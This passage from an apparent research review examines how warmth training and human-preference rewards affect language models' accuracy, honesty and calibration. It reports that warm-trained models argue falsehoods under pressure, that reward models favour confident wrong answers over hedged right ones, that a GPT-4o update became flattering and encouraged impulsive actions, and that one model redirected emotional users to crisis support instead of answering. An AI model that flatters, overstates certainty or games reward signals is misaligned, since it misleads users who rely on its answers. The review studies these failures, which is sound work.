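The most important control was training models to be cold. The researchers had GPT-4o strip the warmth from the warm rewrites, then trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the direct, unemotional versions. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Since the cold answers were made from the warm ones, they probably contained most of the factual mistakes GPT-4o had introduced while adding warmth, so those mistakes are unlikely to explain the warm models' errors.

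According to the press release, "Warmth itself is the cause". The evidence for this is fairly good for Qwen-32B, which lost 9.7 points on plain questions after warmth training and 1.2 after cold training. Llama-70B's results are harder to interpret because it lost 4.8 points after warmth training but gained 7.1 after cold training, so more than half of the difference between the two versions came from the cold version's improvement. Training a model to be concise and direct may help it on factual tests, and this benefit could hide damage from training on the conversations themselves. GPT-4o's cold version also needed gentler training settings than its warm version, which makes that comparison less exact.

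Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold answers may differ in more than warmth. An answer in the original tone would have been a better comparison than a cold one.

Putting similar instructions for warmth in a system prompt, without any training, had smaller and less consistent effects. Qwen-32B's accuracy fell 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B's accuracy rose 4.4 points on plain questions and barely changed on those with a false belief.

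### The same conversations without added warmth

Shi and colleagues made the missing comparison. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset with more conversations (15,870) and made three versions of it. The first kept the assistant's original responses. The second used warm rewrites based on the earlier study's instructions. The third varied the tone by subject, with direct answers to factual questions and warm responses to personal troubles.

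They trained three models of about eight billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a variant of DeepSeek-R1) on each version. The table gives the change in each model's score, in percentage points. The number before the slash is for training on the original responses, and the number after it is for the warm ones.

| Test | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
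| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| GSM8K | −14 / +2 | +1 / −3 | −27 / −23 |
| MASK (honesty) | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |

Training on the original responses lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points across the three models and the first three tests, compared with 5.9 for training on warm responses and 5.8 for training on the version with varied tone. If warmth had caused most of the loss, the models trained on the original responses should have done much better than the others.

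This fits Shi and colleagues' argument that much of the loss comes from a mismatch between ShareGPT's conversations and the tests' single questions. DeepSeek may have been especially vulnerable because it normally reasons at length before answering, and ShareGPT's responses don't include this.

This comparison has its own weakness, because another model had rewritten the warm training responses but not the original ones. Rewriting may have made the warm responses clearer or more consistent, offsetting some of the harm from warmth. To rule this out, researchers would need to have the same model rewrite every original response in a neutral tone.

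The results also don't rule out an effect of warmth. On TriviaQA, Llama and Qwen scored four points lower after warm training than after training on the original responses. Some of that gap could come from the marking, which required an exact match and could penalise a correct answer worded differently. In the same comparison, however, DeepSeek scored nine points higher after warm training.

### Warm prompts help some models and hurt others

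Shi and colleagues also tested the earlier study's warm system prompt on two models, comparing it with a prompt that asked for direct, concise answers and no emotional language:

| Test | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.5% to 84.6% | 39.0% to 64.6% |
| TriviaQA | 73.2% to 62.0% | 66.4% to 69.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 82.0% to 80.9% | 74.3% to 57.9% |
| MedQA | 75.6% to 73.2% | 55.0% to 42.6% |
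| Medical-o1 (medical reasoning) | 60.9% to 63.3% | 43.4% to 21.7% |

Warmth made GPT-4o-mini worse at maths, while Llama's maths score rose by more than 25 points and its medical reasoning score halved. Shi and colleagues suggest that the long warm prompt happened to help Llama organise its reasoning. The test instructions may also have contributed, because they asked for only a number as the answer. The same Llama model scored 77% on GSM8K in the earlier study, which prompted it to work through each problem step by step. Its 39% in Shi and colleagues' test is therefore a poor measure of how well it can do maths, and changes in that score may depend on how much working the model writes out.

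A more selective prompt limited warmth to cases where the user raised something emotional. GPT-4o-mini then scored 90.4% in maths and 74.6% on TriviaQA, close to or above its scores with the plain prompt. Llama's score on MedQA rose to 61.8%. However, the selective prompt also included instructions never to sacrifice accuracy and to correct wrong assumptions, either of which could have helped regardless of tone.

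### Training that matches the task

If a mismatch between training and testing causes the loss, training on material closer to the tests should prevent it. Shi and colleagues assembled 4,803 examples from sources such as maths problems, medical exams and mental health conversations. GPT-4o wrote two sets of answers to them. One was warm throughout, and the other used a tone chosen for each domain:

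| Domain | Tone | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, logic and law | Direct | 39.6% |
| Medicine and safety | Professional | 29.1% |
| Emotional support | Warm | 16.7% |
| Users who are mistaken or seeking agreement | Firm | 14.6% |

With this material, training for warmth barely reduced accuracy. Llama's scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA didn't change, and the average loss on these tests across the three models was about half a point. None of the training examples came from TruthfulQA or TriviaQA, so practice on similar questions is a less likely explanation for the results on those two tests.

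But the amount of training also changed. The new dataset was less than a third the size of the ShareGPT one, so the models had less opportunity to forget what they knew. They may also have learned less warmth. On CounselBench, which rates the empathy of replies to mental health questions from 1 to 5, warm ShareGPT training had raised Llama's score from 3.47 to 4.28. The new warm training raised it only to 3.61, and lowered Qwen's from 3.95 to 3.56. CounselBench covers only 100 distinct questions, and separate empathy ratings were more favourable to the warm models. Still, learning less warmth could be one reason the models lost little accuracy.

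Choosing the tone by domain didn't make the models more accurate than using warmth throughout. On TruthfulQA and MedQA, the uniformly warm models did at least as well in every case. The varied tone had a clearer advantage on MASK, which checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. One prompt asks for a persuasive article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. These are the honesty scores:

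| Model | Original | Warm throughout | Tone chosen by domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Honesty fell in all three models after warm training, even though their accuracy on factual questions held up. A model can correctly answer a question about the moon landing and still argue that it never happened, so tests of factual knowledge alone would miss this problem. With only 125 prompts, Qwen's nine-point drop could be due to chance, but Llama's 23-point drop probably isn't.

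Warmth may still not be the cause, because this experiment lacked the neutral-tone control that Shi and colleagues had added to their ShareGPT experiment. There, warm models scored higher on MASK than those trained on the original responses, and Qwen's honesty doubled under both kinds of training. Features of the data other than warmth evidently have a strong effect on MASK scores. The varied version also included firm answers to mistaken users, which may have taught models to stand by the facts as well as to sound firm.

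In an additional experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded empathy. The model's CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, its scores on MASK and TriviaQA each fell by about six points, and its maths score didn't change. This was a single run on one model, but the result is consistent with the finding that warmth can lower honesty without making a model less capable overall.

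### How much of the loss warmth explains

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest because they tested different things. The cold control shows that training on 1,617 rewritten ShareGPT conversations doesn't necessarily make a large model less accurate. The comparison with original responses shows that training a small model on 15,870 of those responses can make it less accurate even without added warmth.

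The larger study also trained its models much more heavily. They were trained on about five times as many conversations, counting repeats, and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, was twice as high for the open models. Heavier training makes a model more likely to lose old abilities, so it's unclear whether the original responses would have done similar damage in the first study.

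Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that both groups fine-tuned. In the first study, warmth training increased its errors on plain questions by only a quarter of a point. The large increases came when users were sad or stated false beliefs. The first group didn't train a cold version of this model, and the second group didn't train any of the larger models in which the cold control had worked best, so no model has had both controls.

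Ibrahim and colleagues let models answer in their own words, while Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA. If warmth mainly affects how a model handles a conversation, multiple-choice tests could miss much of the harm to accuracy.

The second study also provides little evidence about false beliefs. In its sycophancy test, the user stated a view on philosophy, politics or AI research and then asked for the model's opinion, so agreeing wasn't necessarily an error. The original models agreed with the user at least 93% of the time, which left little room for warmth training to make them more sycophantic.

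It did test emotional remarks, but only on Llama, DeepSeek and their task-matched versions. It added lines such as "I'm so frustrated right now" to factual questions. These remarks lowered the original Llama's medical reasoning score from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred users to crisis support instead of answering. The warm version's score fell only from 53% to 49%. So warmth doesn't always make a model more vulnerable to emotional remarks, though the warm version had also been trained on medical questions.

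The evidence against warmth is strongest for Qwen-32B, which lost far more accuracy from warm training than from cold training and did worst when users were sad or mistaken. For small models answering plain questions, the conversations and training settings explain the losses at least as well as warmth does. The successful task-matched training supports the separability view on accuracy, because the models learned from warm answers and still got about as many questions right. Its MASK results are a reason not to extend that conclusion to honesty.

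A better test would be to train the first study's five models on four versions of its 1,617 conversations: the original responses, neutral rewrites, warm rewrites and cold rewrites. If neutral and warm training reduced accuracy by similar amounts, warmth would not be the cause. Adding sad remarks and false beliefs to the questions would show whether the effects of warmth depend on what the user says. All five models date from 2024, so researchers would also need to include current ones.

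### When lost accuracy becomes overconfidence

Neither study measured expressed certainty. In the first, the grader marked even a tentative answer wrong if it supported the false answer or contradicted the right one. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral-Small wrongly favoured the escape but added that there was "no definitive proof". The warm GPT-4o expressed much more certainty when it wrongly replied that the deadliest war the United States stayed out of "is actually World War II".

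Ibrahim and colleagues also excluded most refusals, including those in which a model said it didn't know, and counted them separately. After warmth training, Llama-70B declined 50 of 14,000 medical prompts, down from 633, and Llama-8B declined 56, down from 708. But the counts don't show a consistent change in certainty, because all five warm models declined more trivia questions than the originals. The drop in medical refusals could mean that the warm models were more willing to answer when unsure, but many of the medical refusals may have been for safety reasons.

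Whether the extra errors made the models overconfident depends on how their stated confidence changed:

Change in overconfidence = change in average stated confidence − change in accuracy

On plain questions, the five models' average accuracy fell from about 81% to 75%. For Qwen-32B with a sad and mistaken user, it fell from 77% to 49%. The table combines these real accuracy figures with invented confidence levels, assuming that the original models state 85% on average:

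| Warm model's stated confidence | Plain questions (75% right) | Qwen-32B, sad and mistaken user (49% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 85% | Overconfident by 10 points, up from 4 | Overconfident by 36 points, up from 8 |
| Falls to 79% | Overconfident by 4 points, as before | Overconfident by 30 points, up from 8 |
| Falls to 57% | Underconfident by 18 points | Overconfident by 8 points, as before |

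A fixed reduction in stated confidence wouldn't correct the overconfidence, because the loss of accuracy varies with the situation. Lowering confidence by six points would be enough for plain questions but would leave Qwen-32B badly overconfident when the user is sad and mistaken. Lowering it by 28 points would make the models far too underconfident about everything else.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides some related evidence. The researchers rewarded a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers, then measured its calibration on MMLU questions it hadn't trained on. Despite the paper's title, expected calibration error rose by only 0.006, a statistically insignificant change. Training a model to be agreeable may therefore leave its calibration on ordinary exam questions largely intact. But the experiment rewarded agreement rather than warmth, and warm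 models are most at risk of overconfidence when the user is upset or wrong.

Researchers could investigate that risk without training another model, because the first study already produced more than 400,000 answers. Raters could compare how certain the original and warm models sounded when they were wrong.

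## Whether human ratings teach models to sound certain

The warm models in those experiments learned from examples. Companies also train assistants on people's ratings of their answers, and if the reward view is right, this teaches the model people's preference for certainty. Raters do miss more errors in assertive answers, and the reward models that stand in for raters give lower scores to answers that express doubt. It is less clear how overconfident this makes the finished assistants.

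### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

In preference training, a reward model learns from raters' choices between answers, and the assistant then learns to write answers that score well. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a rater chooses answer A:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

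When two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% probability of being the rater's choice. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. During training, the penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. If raters tend to choose assertive answers, adding points for assertiveness can lower the penalty.

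Suppose it learns to award 2 points for a correct answer and 0.5 for an assertive one. It still scores "I think it's Canberra" above "It's definitely Sydney", by 2 points to 0.5, and predicts that 82% of raters would agree. But the assistant's training depends on average scores over many answers:

| Assistant | Answers right | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 75% | 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 |
| Assertive | 70% | 0.70 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.9 |

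Training favours the assertive assistant, even though that assistant makes five more mistakes per hundred answers. Under this scoring, assertiveness raises an assistant's score as much as a 25-percentage-point gain in accuracy would.

A real model may be able to earn the whole bonus for sounding certain without losing any accuracy. Dropping "I think" from every answer is enough, and it is much easier than getting more answers right. The answers then express more certainty than before with no change in accuracy.

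### Errors that raters miss in assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this problem in 2023. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions. One instruction told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" manner. Paid raters looked for errors without seeing the instructions, and could use Wikipedia or Google to check facts. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows how many answers each group marked as containing a factual error:

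| Hidden instruction | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are rough because they checked only about 60 answers per instruction and knew what the experiment was testing. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between raters and researchers was about four times as wide for assertive answers as for cautious ones, which is hard to attribute to length alone.

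Other raters scored the answers' overall quality and assertiveness. The two scores correlated at 0.68, so they shared about 46% of their variation. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness made answers seem better or good answers seemed more assertive. The rating form also defined assertiveness as how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and people are likely to find a good answer persuasive.

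The instructions also changed more than how certain the answers sounded. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction explained how to make ordinary gin instead, which a rater would mark down whatever they thought of hedging. Under the assertive instruction, Llama 2's answer began "Ah, sloe gin! A classic, delicious, and versatile drink", which is lively as well as assertive.

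Hosking and colleagues also suspected that preference training had made Llama 2 more assertive. Its answers were more assertive than those of Cohere's Command when raters thought them equally good. The researchers called this evidence preliminary because the two companies had trained different models in different ways. Cohere had also used preference scores to train Command, though by another method, so the comparison included no model trained without human feedback.

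*Relying on the Unreliable* made a closer comparison, using successive versions of GPT-3. When prompts asked for expressions of confidence, the versions without preference training hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the version with preference training expressed certainty more often than it hedged. Llama 2's chat models also expressed certainty more often than their base models, but they were trained on written examples as well as preferences, so the difference may not come from preference training alone.

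### Reward models penalise doubt

The evidence suggests a dislike of doubt more than a taste for certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant on questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In the preference data used to train that model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. People therefore showed a small dislike of hedges and no liking for words such as "definitely".

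More recent reward models have a stronger bias against hedged answers. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers on four sets of questions. When the correct answer contained this hedge, the models scored it above an unhedged wrong answer less often, with an average drop of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was smallest for the OpenAssistant model, the oldest of the five, at 9.4 points, and ranged from 23 to 31 points for the other four.

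Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the strongest reward models, scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one only 46% of the time on MMLU. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher 2.4% of the time. A model trained on these scores would do better to state a wrong answer plainly ("The answer is Sydney") than to express doubt about it, which is the opposite of what OpenAI asks for in its Model Spec.

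The researchers removed most of this bias without retraining the reward models. They computed a vector for hedging in much the same way as a persona vector, then removed that component from each model's activations before scoring. The penalty for hedging nearly disappeared in four of the models and became a small bonus in the OpenAssistant one. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. This supports the separability view, since reducing the penalty did not make the models worse at identifying good answers overall.

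Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, expressed confidence in numbers instead of phrases. They attached a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to answers that people had chosen or rejected. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when people had rejected the answer. Leng and colleagues describe this as a bias towards high confidence, but a penalty for doubt could produce the same result, because a low score also expresses doubt.

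### Whether the trained assistant becomes overconfident

A biased reward model does harm only if the assistant learns from the bias. Leng and colleagues asked two models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, before and after preference training. The ratings were fairly spread out before training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

Higher ratings are not a problem if accuracy rises enough to match. The researchers therefore measured calibration error on six tests, and also tried two other kinds of preference training. The table shows the error for Llama3-8B when it answered directly, in percentage points:

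| Test | Before preference training | Standard training | Training that asked for confidence | Asked for confidence, with corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 |
| SciQ (science) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 |
| Object counting | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 |

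Leng and colleagues write that standard preference training worsened calibration, but in one of the two models they trained, it improved calibration on four of six tests. In the other, Mistral-7B, it changed calibration error only slightly in most cases.

Standard training may have done little harm because its prompts didn't include a request for the model's confidence, so the model couldn't earn a higher reward by stating a high number. When the researchers added that request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, the error rose above the standard version's on five tests. Llama's stated confidence also became almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

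They then corrected the reward model by training it to prefer high confidence scores on good answers and low ones on bad answers. This reduced the error on all six tests, and the assistant did about as well on tests of conversation as after standard training. This comparison is the best evidence here that a reward model's bias can make an assistant overconfident, because the researchers asked for confidence in the same way in both kinds of training but used different reward models. However, the effect was smaller in Mistral, and both models are small and date from 2023 or 2024.

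The table also shows that much of the overconfidence existed before preference training. At that stage, Llama got 12% of the maths questions right when answering directly. Its calibration error of 86 points means its stated confidence averaged about 98%.

### What people vote for

The public also rates AI models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) found that adjusting for the length and formatting of answers changed the ranking.

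LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) extended the analysis to tone. A language model sorted answers into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers, defined as extremely enthusiastic, excited and cheerful, beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That is a lead of nearly 0.6 points in the Bradley–Terry formula, slightly more than the bonus for assertiveness in the example above.

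Enthusiasm probably explains only part of that lead. In a regression that included length, formatting and tone, length had a coefficient of 0.24, compared with 0.03 for a very positive tone. Emojis had almost no effect. The analysis also can't rule out that cheerful answers were better in other ways. Arena, as the site is now called, gives the same warning about length, since a long answer may include a fuller explanation of its reasoning.

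These votes concern pleasantness rather than certainty, and LMArena's own sample answers show that the two can differ widely. A "positive" sample is both friendly and hedged ("The term you might be thinking of is"). A "very negative" one is curt, certain and correct, stating that Egypt "was never transported across the Golden Gate Bridge". In the "very positive" sample, the model claims, with emojis and a list of sources, that James Dean owned a Doberman called Kirk. That answer looks invented. William Shatner, who played Captain Kirk and kept Dobermans, is a more likely owner.

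*Feedback Forensics* did measure certainty in Arena votes. For each pair of answers, a language model judged which one showed more of a trait, if either did. The toolkit then calculated how strongly votes went with the trait:

Strength = relevance × (agreement − 0.5) / 0.5

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the answers differed on the trait, and agreement is how often voters chose the answer that had more of it. More confident statements had a strength of 0.10, which could mean, for example, that the answers differed in confidence in half the pairs and voters chose the more confident one in 60% of those. Admitting limitations or uncertainty had a strength of −0.05.

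Voters mildly preferred confident answers. Their preference for factually correct answers, as judged by the language model, was similarly strong at 0.11, and the same answers may often have been both confident and correct. Voters also preferred longer answers, which may contain more confident statements. These figures therefore can't establish that voters chose answers because they were confident.

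Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known model whose manner may have helped it on Arena. In 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for chat, which fell in the ranking when Arena adjusted for style and sentiment. *Feedback Forensics* found that this version was far more enthusiastic and complimentary than the public release but admitted uncertainty about as much. It may have won votes by being charming, without claiming to know more.

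*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models overvalue vague answers, as well as long or jargon-heavy ones. "Australia's capital is one of its major cities" commits to less than "I think it's Canberra" but contains no hedge, so a reward model could favour it and penalise the hedged answer.

None of these studies varied tone and certainty independently. Researchers could easily do so by having reward models score the four answers about Canberra from the start of this report, then the same four answers with Sydney in place of Canberra. If a lively tone offset the penalty for "I think", an engaging persona could reduce the reward a model loses by expressing honest doubt.

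### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Ratings can also change a product that millions of people use. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

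A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in most of the company's tests, and the users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

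The episode supports part of the reward view, because users' approval appears to have made a widely used assistant behave worse. But OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and had changed several things at once, so it couldn't attribute the problem to the ratings alone.

The problems with OpenAI's GPT-4o update concerned flattery and agreement, not stated certainty. OpenAI reported that the model validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Such an assistant may sound less certain than it should when it agrees with a hesitant user, and more certain when it praises a reckless plan. To find out whether the update made GPT-4o more overconfident overall, researchers would need to compare its answers to factual questions from before and after the change. OpenAI's accounts don't include this comparison.

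### Tests that reward guessing

Models can also become overconfident without human raters or a persona. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that common tests encourage models to guess. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, guessing every time earns about 30 points and produces about 70 wrong answers, while saying "I don't know" every time earns no points.

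A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If each wrong answer loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). This confidence threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

Training experiments suggest that the choice of reward affects how well a model's confidence is calibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained three small models using different automatic rewards and no human ratings. Qwen 2.5 was overconfident when trained with a reward for correct answers alone, but well calibrated when trained with a reward based on the Brier score. The other two models showed a similar pattern, except in one case that the researchers attributed to badly formatted answers.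 A reward for correctness alone doesn't penalize overconfidence, whereas the Brier score is best when stated confidence matches the chance of being right.

This explanation accounts for confident wrong answers better than for missing hedges. A test that checks only for the word "Canberra" gives the same mark to "I think it's Canberra" and "It's definitely Canberra", so it encourages a model to answer but not to sound sure. By contrast, hedging does affect the scores that raters and reward models give.

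Both influences can operate in the same training. OpenAI says that when it designs rewards it considers, among other things, whether answers are correct and whether users like them. Rewarding correct answers could teach an assistant to guess, and rewarding answers that users like could teach it to leave out "I think". If so, penalising wrong answers in tests would reduce the guessing, but the remaining answers might still contain too few hedges.

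## How an assistant's tone affects trust and persuasion

People who rate answers only choose the one they prefer, whereas users must decide whether to act on an answer. In experiments, a friendly or conversational manner makes people trust an assistant more, but it seems to change their behaviour much less than stated certainty does. In political arguments, the number of factual claims an assistant makes predicts well how persuasive it will be, but the large persuasion studies didn't test a confident tone on its own.

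### Friendly greetings in a trivia game

*REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured reliance with a trivia game. Players saw a question, such as "What is the capital of Estonia?", and the opening words of an assistant's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but never the answer itself. If they relied on the assistant, they gained points when it was right and lost points when it was wrong. If they said they would look the answer up later, they scored nothing. The points didn't affect their pay.

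The openings were phrases that nine public language models often produced. Some expressed certainty ("Undoubtedly it's"), some moderate certainty ("I believe it's") and some uncertainty ("It could be").

In the first experiment, 50 people played with two assistants that used the same mix of phrases. One of the two also began a random half of its replies with a greeting. Players then rated each assistant's warmth and competence. The table shows how each greeting changed the ratings and how often people relied on the assistant:

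| Greeting | Warmth | Competence | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help!" | +49.2% | +7.3% | +2.9% |
| "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" | +44.8% | +15.3% | +2.5% |
| "Thank you for the question!" | +33.8% | +10.4% | +1.1% |
| "I'm here to help." | +25.5% | +2.8% | +0.1% (not significant) |
| "I can assist you with that." | +12.7% | +4.8% | +1.7% |
| Average | +33.2% | +8.1% | +1.7% |

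Greetings made the assistant seem much warmer but hardly changed what people did. The greeting that added the least warmth increased reliance more than two of the warmer ones did.

The paper's abstract reports a far larger figure, that people rely 30% more on models they perceive as more competent. To get this figure, the researchers grouped players by how their impressions of the two assistants differed, then compared reliance between the groups. All the players had used the same greeting assistant, so the greetings can't explain why some relied on it more than others. People may rely on an assistant because they think it is competent. But the players gave their ratings after the game, so they may also have rated the assistant as competent because they had relied on it. A liking for friendly software might also lead someone both to rely on the assistant and to rate it as competent.

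The correlation between perceived competence and reliance was 0.96, but the researchers apparently calculated it from group averages. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so it tends to produce much higher correlations than individual data would.

Stated certainty affected players' reliance on the assistant much more than greetings did. In the second experiment, players relied on the assistant 95% of the time when it used a phrase expressing certainty and 10% when it used one expressing uncertainty. The subject of the question also mattered more than a greeting. In the third experiment, when the assistant used moderately certain phrases, players relied on it 58.5% of the time in college maths and 49.6% in law.

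The game probably exaggerates the effect of stated certainty, because players who can't see an answer have little else to judge it by. But this should also have made the greetings more likely to have an effect. A stronger objection is that a greeting in half the replies adds very little personality, and a persona that is warm throughout could have a larger effect.

### How a confident manner changes the meaning of a hedge

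The second experiment also tested whether people interpret a phrase differently depending on how the assistant usually talks. Two assistants replied to the same 30 geography questions. Both used phrases that expressed moderate certainty for 20 of them. For the other ten, one assistant expressed certainty and the other expressed uncertainty.

Players relied on the moderate phrases from the usually certain assistant 52.4% of the time, and on the same phrases from the unsure one 57.4% of the time. (The paper's text gives 49% and 54%, the same gap.) The difference reached 20% for some phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's". Players seem to read the same words as doubt from a speaker who often says "I'm certain" and as confidence from one who often says "It could be".

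Users of an enthusiastic assistant that says "definitely" in most of its answers may take "I'm pretty sure it's Canberra" as a warning, while users of a cautious assistant would find it reassuring. So the two groups might not rely equally on answers that begin "I'm pretty sure", even if both assistants were right equally often when they said it.

The confident assistant still did better overall. These figures imply that players relied on it about 67% of the time across all 30 questions, compared with 41% for the unsure one. They also rated it as more competent (3.35 out of 5, against 2.45), and more of them wanted to play another round with it (74%, against 40%). These results give companies the incentive that the reward view describes.

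### Conversational chatbots and false health advice

The trivia players never saw an answer, so the game couldn't show whether a pleasant manner makes people believe something false. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested this with 477 people, according to McVerry's Penn State University account, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026). The researchers told participants they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a sample prompt and received false information from a chatbot with either a highly conversational style or a less conversational one. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

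People who used the more conversational chatbot found its information more credible, even when it was blatantly wrong. Liao and Sundar link this to the conversational style, which weakened the common assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgment.

McVerry doesn't say how large the effect was. Every participant received false information, so the experiment can't show whether the conversational style made people worse at spotting errors or more trusting of all answers, including true ones. "Conversational" also covers more than tone. Sundar notes that a chatbot's reply seems tailored to the user's question, which could make it more believable without making it warmer or more certain.

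The researchers also varied what help people had in checking the claim. Some had none, some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, and others had a button for checking the evidence, which was optional for some and compulsory for the rest. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button; the icon alone didn't reduce it. Nearly half of those given the option checked. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, like those who paid for feedback in the weight-guessing experiment by Sah and colleagues, so the compulsory button is the better test of whether checking itself reduces trust. However, the account doesn't give its results separately.

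Fuller warnings may lower trust more than an icon does. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 384 people who saw structured messages about the risks of using language models for health information rated their trust in the models at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 among the 116 people who saw no such message. But the messages made no significant difference to how confident people felt about deciding when a model would be safe to use.

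### Warmth and competence varied separately

A conversational chatbot may seem both friendlier and more capable than a stiff one. To separate these qualities, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, prompted Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth, and independently varied its competence in the same way. Each of 58 people, mostly of student age, had two exchanges with all nine combinations, on a topic such as biology or relationship advice. They rated their trust in each version on a seven-point scale:

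| Change in the chatbot | Rise in trust |
|---|---|
| Competence, minimal to medium | 1.97 points |
| Competence, medium to maximal | 0.34 points |
| Warmth, minimal to medium | 0.54 points |
| Warmth, medium to maximal | 0.06 points (not significant) |

Over the full range, competence affected trust about four times as much as warmth did. Warmth mainly affected how human the chatbot seemed, which competence didn't significantly change.

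Nearly all the benefit of warmth came from not being cold. Commercial assistants are already fairly friendly, so making them livelier might not increase trust much. However, a friendly manner apparently increased trust in an incompetent chatbot about as much as in a competent one, although the experiment had 58 participants and could have missed a modest difference.

In a parallel experiment with 57 other people, trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed that it understood the user's state of mind, but not when it seemed to share the user's feelings. This suggests that some warm behaviour earns trust because it looks like good listening, which is closer to competence than affection.

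Participants in both experiments reported their trust but didn't have to act on any advice. The competence prompts also changed how capable and coherent the chatbot was, so the large effect of competence doesn't show what happens when an assistant merely sounds competent.

### Facts and political persuasion

Researchers can measure an assistant's persuasive influence by how far it moves people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiments, with 76,977 people in the UK and 19 language models. In each conversation, a model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

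The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. The most successful was to give plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on average. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Deep canvassing, a campaigning method that relies on sympathetic listening, did worse than the basic instruction, as did recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values. Tailoring arguments to the individual by various methods added less than half a point.

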